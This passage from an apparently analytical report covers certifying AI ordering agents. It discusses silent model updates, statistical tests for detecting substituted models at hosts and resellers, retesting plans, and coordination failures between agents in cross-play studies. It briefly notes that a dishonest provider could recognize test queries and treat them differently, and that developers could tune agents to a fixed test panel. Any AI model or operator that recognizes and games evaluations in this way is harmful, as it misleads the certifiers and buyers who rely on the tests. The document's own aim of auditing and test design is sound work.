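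A similar episode followed in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes it to three product changes that left the model's weights untouched. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, but users soon complained, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month. Another added an instruction to the system prompt to write less, which hurt code quality and lasted four days. Anthropic says neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

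Companies wrote these accounts because something had gone wrong, so the accounts show that harmful updates can pass good tests, but not how often this happens.

### Changes in format and changes in ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. But the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, despite the instruction to return only code. Once the researchers removed these marks, 70% of its programs passed, so the model had become better at programming even though it followed that instruction less reliably.

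The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that the study had found changes in behaviour but no loss of ability. It pointed out that the questions about prime numbers used only primes. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", so testing only primes made a change in the default guess look like a large loss of ability. In a later edition, Chen and colleagues added 500 random composite numbers, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. The critics had used composites without small factors, which are harder to recognize, and found all the versions about equally bad. The measured decline on this task therefore depends on which numbers the tester picks.

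The distinction between behaviour and ability is useful to a developer, who can fix a format much more easily than a lost skill, but it makes little difference to the buyer. If a new version of the seller's agent adds a comment to the date field, the two records won't match, however well the model understands dates.

Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, a control that any comparison of versions needs. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions changed. The two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of answers and the two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so most of the 27% came from the update.

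### Detecting changes that nobody announces

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares a sample of a service's answers with a sample from a trusted copy of the model. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration, such as compressed weights, 77% of the time. In summer 2024, audits costing less than a dollar each flagged 11 of 31 hosted versions of four Llama models as different from the trusted copies.

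Continuous monitoring requires even cheaper tests. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each service reported for the first token of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected open models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI services. No provider confirmed a change, so some of the 37 may be false alarms. The method also works only on services that report probabilities, and only 23% of those on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, did so.

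*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts on which the model's top two tokens are almost tied, so that the first word varies between requests even at temperature zero. A slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one word then appears every time. The researchers sent up to five such prompts three times a day to each of 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The host's public log confirmed one of these changes, showing that the host had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice the size.

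Some hosts may send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) collects one answer to each of 200 prompts and counts those that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The false alarm rate on honest hosts was at most 6.9%. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect, and in one setting the test never caught it.

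*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests services by asking them for random numbers, because each model has its own biases in choosing them. Among pairs of models that were distinct enough to test, the method caught a 30% substitution 85% of the time, with 1.7% false positives. It also found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of hosts offering the same model. If a certifier cancelled certificates over any detectable difference, nearly every agent that changed hosts would therefore lose its certificate. Such a difference, like a shift in *AgentAssay*'s fingerprints, is only a reason to rerun the agent's own tests.

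Unofficial resellers are a more serious problem. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked 24 services that claimed to give access to well-known models, and 11 failed the identity test. On a set of medical questions, one Gemini model scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A reseller that passes can still switch models the next day. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a dishonest provider could also recognize test queries and treat them differently. Checks on ordinary output would be harder to evade. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, detect changes in a model from the linguistic features of its text, and a certifier might apply this method to logged negotiations.

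### Why a small change in weights can matter

Suppose that the seller's agent is about to write a delivery date and the two leading tokens are "3" and "10". If d is the score of "3" minus the score of "10", and T is the temperature, the probability of choosing "3" over "10" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Now a tiny update moves d from −0.01 to +0.01.

| Temperature | Chance of "3" before | Chance of "3" after |
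|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 73% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

If d had been 5, the same update would have changed almost nothing at any of these temperatures. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, inputs with exact ties become infinitely sensitive to small changes in the weights, while inputs with a clear winner become completely insensitive.

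A small random change would therefore leave the results on most orders unchanged and flip a few close calls, some from right to wrong and some from wrong to right. The failure rate might barely move even though the agent now fails on different orders. An estimated failure rate might still be roughly right after the update, but results from a fixed list of tests would be less reliable because the new version can fail an order that the old one passed.

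But training pushes the weights in a chosen direction, not a random one, and can shift many answers the same way, as it did with GPT-4o. The effects also spread beyond the subject of the training. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on programming examples, and the way it continued Wikipedia passages changed detectably after a single pass through the data. A detectable change may be harmless, but a developer can't assume that an update meant for one task won't affect others.

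### How much old evidence should count

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google had released four models in seven weeks. An AIUC-1 assessment can also take seven weeks. A developer doesn't have to adopt every release, but a model that is the newest when an assessment starts may be two or three releases old when it ends.

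The simplest policy is to discard all the old evidence. If an encounter takes ten minutes and the laboratory runs 100 at a time, it can finish the 299-run plan for a 1% limit in half an hour, for a few thousand dollars. The certifier could review the company's controls once a year and repeat only the test runs for each new version.

Another policy is to retest only the functions that the update affects. This works for conventional software because engineers can trace which parts of a program depend on the part that changed. If the developer raises the gate's spending cap, the laboratory can rerun only the gate's tests. Nobody can trace dependencies through a language model this way. For example, the instruction to write less also made Claude Code's code worse, which a retest of answer length would have missed. Even adding a tool can have side effects, because its description becomes part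 of the model's input for every decision.

A certifier could also carry the old evidence forward at a discount. If each of the old version's 299 failure-free runs counts as a fraction w of a new run, the new version needs

n ≥ 299 − 299w

runs without a failure. The table gives the chance that a new version passes if the update has raised its failure rate to 1%.

| Weight of an old run | New runs needed | Chance that the worse version passes |
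|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% |
| ¼ | 225 | 10% |
| ½ | 150 | 22% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

The discount saves test runs by giving up protection against the event the retest is meant to catch, so it is reasonable only if that event is rare. Suppose the old version failed 0.1% of the time, and an update either leaves that rate unchanged or raises it to 1%. The certifier wants no more than 2% of the new versions it approves to have the higher failure rate.

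| Share of updates that do harm | New failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 337 |
| 10% | 188 |
| 5% | 105 |
| 2% | 0 |

The right amount of retesting depends on how often updates do harm, and nobody has measured this for ordering agents. The closest evidence is discouraging. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with its predecessor at OpenAI and found that 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour had changed substantially in frequency, though a change can be an improvement.

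Counting old runs at a discount would save the most money when the limit on failures is very strict. At $10 a run, repeating a test for a limit of one failure in 100,000 runs costs $3 million per version. But to justify the discount, the certifier would have to know how often updates push an agent above that limit, which would take hundreds of thousands of runs on each of many versions. Until somebody pays for those runs, certifiers should discard old runs of the model when the limit is around 1%, and rely on gates for rare disasters, because tests of the gates remain valid after a model update.

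### Pinning a version

A developer can avoid most of these questions by pinning the model, or using one fixed version until a successor has passed. The evidence then stays relevant, and the developer chooses when to switch. The lack of detected changes at OpenAI's 19 services suggests that some providers do keep their versions stable. But the software that runs a pinned model can still change, and the faults of 2025 affected customers who had asked for Sonnet 4 and were getting it. Providers also retire old versions, which OpenAI kept for only a few months in 2023. A company that runs an open model on its own machines avoids both problems, but it has to buy the hardware and get the serving software right.

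The main drawback of pinning is that fixes arrive late. Suppose a new version would cut the seller's mismatch rate from 0.8% to 0.2%, and certification takes six weeks. A buyer with 1,000 orders a month would have about eight avoidable mismatches while waiting, which is tolerable. Waiting is much worse if partners have discovered the made-up policy clause that gets them cheap chairs. A certificate should therefore allow emergency fixes. The developer could release the fix at once, complete the 299 runs within a few days, and have a person approve every large discount until then.

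### Measuring consecutive versions

To find out how often updates do harm, certifiers could follow 100 updates to agents already in use. For each update, a laboratory would run the old and new versions on 1,000 freshly sampled orders in the same week, with the same partners. Testing the old version again separates the effect of the update from changes in partners or tools. The 200,000 runs would cost $6,000 at 3 cents each or $2 million at $10 each.

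The laboratory could count a version as bad if it fails five or more times in a test. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time would be counted as bad in only 0.4% of tests, while one that fails 1% of the time would be counted as bad in 97%. If five of 100 tested updates turned a good agent into a bad one, the true share of harmful updates could still be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Depending on that share, the number of new runs justified could be anywhere from zero to about 200. Certifiers who pooled 1,000 updates and found 50 harmful ones could narrow that range to between 70 and 140 runs.

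Before each test, the developer should write down which functions the update will affect. If failures rise about as often in the functions listed as unaffected as in the others, certifiers have no basis for retesting only the affected ones. The laboratory should also record whether the weights, the prompt, the tools, the software or the host changed. If, for example, one prompt edit in 50 did harm, compared with one change of weights in five, certifiers could ask for far fewer test runs after a prompt edit.

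## Must every pair of developers' agents be tested together?

After a new version of the seller's agent passes its laboratory tests, it will meet buyers' agents that it was not tested with. These come from developers whose agents may interpret the same words differently. The surest way to find out whether two agents work together is to run them together, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

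### How the pairs multiply

Suppose n developers each have v versions in use. A laboratory can choose two developers in n(n − 1)/2 ways and a version from each in v² ways, so the number of cross-developer pairs is

v² · n(n − 1)/2

Ten developers form 45 pairs, and if each developer has three versions, each pair has 9 version combinations, which makes 9 × 45 = 405 tests. Each test in the table uses the 299-run plan for a 1% limit.

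| What the laboratory covers | Tests | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 405 | 121,095 |
| Every pair, with each agent as both buyer and seller | 810 | 242,190 |
| Every pair, separately for 50 scenarios | 20,250 | 6,054,750 |
| The pairs that one new version reopens | 27 | 8,073 |
| Every group of three agents from different developers | 3,240 | 968,760 |

At $10 a run, testing the 405 pairs once would cost $1.2 million. Each new version would cost another $81,000, because the laboratory would have to test it with three versions from each of the other nine developers. If every developer released a version each month, the laboratory would make almost a million runs a year. But at 3 cents a run, the 405 pairs would cost only about $3,600, so testing every pair is affordable for short, simple orders. The laboratory would still need access to everyone's live versions, including those of developers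 who haven't applied for a certificate.

Many tests also mean many chances of a wrong acceptance. Suppose 40 of the 405 pairs fail exactly 1% of the time. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the laboratory will approve two of them on average, and has an 87% chance of approving at least one. To keep the risk of any wrong acceptance at 5% even if all 405 pairs are bad, the laboratory can divide the 5% equally among them:

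runs per pair ≥ ln(0.05/405) / ln(0.99)

This gives 896 runs instead of 299. The stricter test rejects more good pairs. A pair that fails 0.1% of the time passes a 299-run test 74% of the time, but an 896-run test only 41% of the time.

Whether the stricter test is worth the extra runs depends on what the certifier promises. A buyer who deals with one supplier needs protection only for that pair, so 299 runs are enough. A certifier who vouches for every pair on a published list needs 896 runs per pair. If the certifier instead approves an agent only when it passes with all 27 partners, 299 runs per pair are enough. But as with separate tests for each kind of order, even good agents would hardly ever pass them all. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time with every partner would pass all 27 tests about three times in 10,000.

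### Conventions that no standard states

Products that use ordinary protocols don't have to be tested in every pairing, because laboratories test each one against the standard. Thirty versions from ten developers need 30 conformance tests, and an eleventh developer with three versions adds three more tests instead of 90 more pairs. This works as long as the standard specifies everything that one product relies on in another. Learned agents acquire many behaviors in training that no standard mentions and nobody has listed.

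Researchers have measured the effect in games, especially Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or rank. Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves tend to invent private codes. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), an agent hints "blue" to tell its partner to play the first card from the left.

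In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed. They then had every pair of agents from the same method play 10,000 games. Testing agents with partners trained separately is called cross-play.

| Training method | Score with its own copy | Cross-play score | Cross-play score without the worst agent |
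|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, then the leading method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

These agents all obeyed the rules of Hanabi, so they would all have passed a conformance test. The SAD agents failed because they used different codes for hints. One agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Removing the worst SAD agent barely helped, so the failures weren't due to a single agent. Among the agents with the extra prediction task, however, one accounted for much of the loss.

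Other-play is a training method that discourages private codes by shuffling the colours separately for each player, so a code that gives blue a special meaning stops working. Hu and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match on any of the first nine levers scores 1 point, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9. Strangers who choose among the nine will match one time in nine, so they do better if both pick the tenth, the only lever that stands out.

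Agents may coordinate less well in larger groups than in pairs. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents scored 23.98 in three-player Hanabi with their own copies but 17.36 in groups of three separately trained agents, a bigger loss than with two players. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same language model in games without communication. The copies scored above the Nash equilibrium, a standard game-theory baseline, in most kinds of two-player game, but most models scored below it in team games with three possible actions. So if a carrier's agent joins the buyer's and the seller's to agree on a delivery slot, good results for each pair are weak evidence that all three will work well together.

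Some evaluations test agents with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced Melting Pot with about 85 scenarios. It lets agents practise in an environment, then puts them among a "background population". According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the agents under test have never met any member of that population in training, though some of their familiar companions are usually present too. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) examined generalization in language-model agents whose interests only partly coincide, as a buyer's and a seller's do over price.

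### When language models meet

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models on a maze and found that almost every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. This happened even though language models learn from much of the same text, which might be expected to give them the shared conventions that game-playing agents have to invent. In the paired runs, each agent saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two had to agree on every move in ordinary language. Each model had 100 runs with its own copy, and each mixed pair had at least 50.

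In one failed run, an agent gave positions as row and column while its partner read them as column and row. The mix-up was hard to notice because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. This is the same kind of mismatch as in the 03/04 delivery problem, except that both agents ran on the same model, Grok 3.

The order of speaking also mattered. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its looser style and no longer set out the whole map. A laboratory that always let the buyer's agent write first could miss a failure that appears when the seller's agent writes first.

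*GPTNT* (2026) tested every pairing of five models on a bomb-disposal game in which one agent, the Defuser, sees the bomb and the other, the Expert, has the manual. Each of the 25 pairings attempted 110 simplified missions, with the clock stopped while the models wrote. The table shows the percentage of missions each pairing solved.

| Defuser | Expert: Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | InternVL 3.5 | Qwen3.5 |
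|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 32.7 | 20.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.3 | 20.9 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.4 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 16.4 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 10.9 |

Each model's own skill in its role explains most of the pattern. InternVL, for example, is a poor Defuser with every partner. But Gemini as Defuser did better with InternVL as its Expert than with GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was the better Expert on average. With 110 missions per pairing, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

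*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) isolates the clash of conventions in a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off to tell Bob which. A correct guess by Bob earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can also remove the wall between Bob and the animal, which deducts 5 points but lets Bob see the animal. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice used "on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2 as Bob treated "on" as the natural signal for the dog. Removing the wall would have guaranteed them 5 points.

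Newer models do much better in some games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models up to two hours to write a program that would play well with strangers' programs. The models could test their programs only against themselves. In six versions of a cooking game, paired programs from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra scored between 137 and 211, while the best earlier methods scored between 6 and 112. Programs by different companies' models also worked together, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were the best combination.

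These results are encouraging, but they don't yet justify dropping pair tests for negotiating agents. The programs played games with fixed moves, and the people who wrote them knew that the goal was compatibility with unfamiliar programs, whereas a developer normally instructs an ordering agent to get good terms for its own company. Hayler and colleagues also found that more capable models weren't reliably better in the cat-and-dog game. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

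### Writing the conventions down

If unstated conventions cause the failures, a certifier can try stating them. Chirra and colleagues tested this with Will-Hanabi, a Hanabi program that follows conventions published by human players. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 when paired with it. When the model received the conventions before writing its programs, the score rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with a copy of itself. The weakest model tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, gained nothing, so publishing a convention doesn't ensure that every agent can apply it.

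General advice helps too. Hayler and colleagues told agents to avoid any plan that relied on an arbitrary convention, and the agents then consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game. But the advice made them too cautious in games where they should have worked out a convention as they played. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), the model Gemma 4 scored 0.7% on coordination in a hard survival game when given only the game's rules. With written coordination rules and cues during play, it scored 8.8%, which is still very low.

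In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to state only facts that one of them had been given, ask for missing facts, combine both views before answering, and recompute the partner's answer. On 32 puzzles, these instructions recovered about 38% of the performance that models lost when each worked with a copy of itself instead of alone. An ordering standard could similarly require every confirmation to repeat the full date, the number of items and the unit of sale. That would remove the known causes of mismatches for all pairs, and the laboratory could use its pair tests to find new causes.

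### Testing fewer pairs

Certifiers can reduce the number of runs in four main ways. The table assumes 30 versions and 299 runs for each pair tested, or for each version when sampling by traffic.

| Method | What the laboratory tests | Runs | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference panel | Each version with five fixed partners (150 pairs) | 44,850 | The panel behaves like the partners in use |
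| Sampling by traffic | Each version with partners drawn in proportion to live orders | 8,970 | The average over partners is what matters |
| Grouping | One pair for each combination of six groups (21 pairs) | 6,279 | Agents in a group share their conventions |
| Prediction | Each version with six others (90 pairs) | 26,910 | Results for tested pairs determine the rest |

With a reference panel, each new version needs tests with five partners instead of 27, but the panel may lack a convention that is common outside it. In Chirra and colleagues' results, Claude Fable 5.1's programs and an older agent trained by off-belief learning scored almost the same with bots trained on human games, 19.34 and 19.70. With Will-Hanabi, they scored 14.87 and 5.19. A panel made up only of bots trained on human games would not have revealed this difference.

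More runs with the same panel can't show how an agent handles kinds of partners the panel lacks. If 10% of partners write dates in an unusual way, a random panel of five has a 59% chance of including none of them, however many orders each partner handles. The laboratory would need 29 partners for a 95% chance of including at least one. Developers can also tune their agents to a panel that never changes, so the certifier should replace some members regularly and keep a few secret. Melting Pot's designers similarly planned to introduce new background populations as agents improve.

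Sampling by traffic draws a new partner for every run, which avoids the problem of a narrow panel. But the result is an average, which can hide a pair of agents that always fails. Suppose the seller's agent handles 99.9% of its orders perfectly, but the other 0.1% come from companies that use one small developer's agent, and every one of those orders ends in a mismatch. The seller's agent would still pass the 299-run plan 74% of the time. Developers' shares of traffic also change whenever a large buyer switches to another developer.

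A short screening test would catch that pair. Running each of the 405 pairs 20 times takes 8,100 runs, about the same as the full plan for one new version. A pair that fails half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20 runs, and one that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance. Screening can't show that a pair's failure rate is below 1%. But by combining it with sampling by traffic, the certifier can put a limit on the average failure rate and rule out the worst incompatibilities with about 17,000 runs instead of 121,000.

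Grouping takes the least testing of the four methods if the groups are right. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) offer some support for grouping. They varied the technical details of one training method, other-play, to produce 11 versions whose agents played a card game competently. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 together on average, compared with 4.89 for separately trained agents from the same version. Small engineering differences evidently did little harm when the training method was the same. The study covers only one game and one method, and it left out 11 other versions whose agents played poorly even with their own copies.

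It is hard to decide which ordering agents are similar enough to group together. Two agents on the same model may look alike until one developer adds the instruction "a week means five working days". If the laboratory had chosen the other agent to represent the group, it would miss the resulting mismatches. It could test a second member of each group with the same partners and split the group if the results differ.

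The simplest rule for predicting a pair's score from the two agents' separate records adds up how far each agent is above or below average. In the bomb game, when each of the 25 pairings is predicted from the other 24, this rule has a typical error of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 12 for guessing the overall average every time. The largest error is for Gemini as Defuser with Sonnet as Expert, where the rule predicts 22% and the actual score was 37%. Errors of that size are tolerable when choosing partners for a game, but they make the rule useless for deciding whether a mismatch rate is above or below 1%.

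Testers also can't assume that a mixed pair will do at least as well as two copies of its weaker member. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise reports that a strong and a weak agent sometimes did worse together than two weak ones.

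Sun and colleagues considered it too expensive to test every pairing of their 11 models, so they paired three strong models with one weak one, GPT-4.1 nano. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, and two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35. One of each scored 0.73, well above the midpoint of 0.61. A statistical model fitted only to same-model pairs explained 41% of the variation among mixed pairs. But its inputs included features of each pair's own conversations, such as their length and how often the agents agreed, so a laboratory would have to run the pair before it could make the prediction. The method also couldn't predict the overall score level for a model that wasn't in the data used to fit it.

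### Agents built on the same few models

Many developers rent their models from the same few companies. If ten developers used only three models between them, there would be six combinations of models, three with the same model on both sides and three with different ones. A laboratory might hope to test six pairs and skip the other 399.

Sharing a model seems to help agents understand each other. Davidson and colleagues found that the odds of a disagreement during a run were 40% lower between copies of one model than in mixed pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash but gained nothing from being paired with GPT-4.1, a stronger model from another company.

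But a shared model doesn't guarantee a shared convention. The two agents that confused rows and columns were copies of each other. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it almost stopped removing the wall in the cat-and-dog game. Instead, it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave its copy no information. Developers also give the same model different instructions, tools and memory. The six combinations are a sensible place to start testing, but testing them can't replace testing all 405 pairs.

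When two agents use the same model, some failures are also harder to see, because agents that misread a date in the same way still produce matching records. Agents on different models might have disagreed and exposed the ambiguity. A low mismatch rate between agents on the same model may therefore partly reflect shared mistakes, so a laboratory should check a sample of their orders against what the buyer wanted.

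A single model update can also affect a large part of the matrix. Suppose four of the ten developers use the same model in all their versions, and its provider replaces it. Only the 135 pairs among the other six developers would be unaffected. The remaining 270 of the 405 pairs, or two-thirds, would have to be tested again. This would take the laboratory 80,730 runs, while several of its customers were waiting for results.

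### How much belongs to the pair

Whether certifiers can safely skip pairs depends on where the variation in success comes from. Psychologists who study relationships have a suitable tool, the Social Relations Model, which *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) cites as a reason to study how language-model agents behave towards particular partners. For a buyer's agent i and a seller's agent j, it would split the failure rate into

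failure rate = average + buyer effect(i) + seller effect(j) + pair effect(i, j) + chance

A few tests per agent reveal almost everything if the pair effects are close to zero, so a panel or a prediction is enough. But if the pair effects are large, tests with other partners can't show how i and j will interact, no matter how many are run. *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (2019) works through an example about advice among colleagues. After allowing for factors such as having the same boss, the first person in each pair accounted for 23% of the remaining variation, the second for 43% and the particular pair for 34%.

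Splitting the variation in the 25 bomb-game scores the same way attributes 68% to the Defuser, 15% to the Expert, and 17% to the pair and chance together. Chance alone would produce about two-fifths of that 17%. The share for the pair and chance is low partly because the scores include two weak models that did badly with every partner, which makes it less reassuring for certifiers. Among the three stronger models, it rises to about 31%. Agents that apply for a certificate will mostly be competent, so they will differ less in individual skill, and pair effects could account for more of the variation. The three stronger models give only nine pairings, which are too few to estimate how much more.

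Nobody has published such a split for ordering agents. A laboratory could produce one by taking one agent from each of ten developers and testing every pair in both roles. With 300 fresh orders for each of the 90 combinations, the 27,000 runs would cost $810 at 3 cents each or $270,000 at $10 each. At an average failure rate of 1%, each combination would have about three failures. If the combinations differed only by chance, the variance of those counts would also be about three. If pair effects typically moved the failure rate up or down by half a percentage point, the variance would be above five, and 90 combinations are enough to detect that difference.

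The laboratory should then repeat the experiment with both agents under written instructions to confirm full dates, quantities and units. If the pair effects largely disappear, certifiers can put the instructions into a standard and test each agent with a modest, changing panel. If the effects persist but come from a handful of bad combinations, screening every pair with 20 runs will find most of them. If moderate effects instead occur across the whole matrix, a single agent's certificate would be a poor guide to how it deals with a particular supplier, and a buyer with five suppliers would do better to pay for 1,495 runs with those suppliers' own agents.
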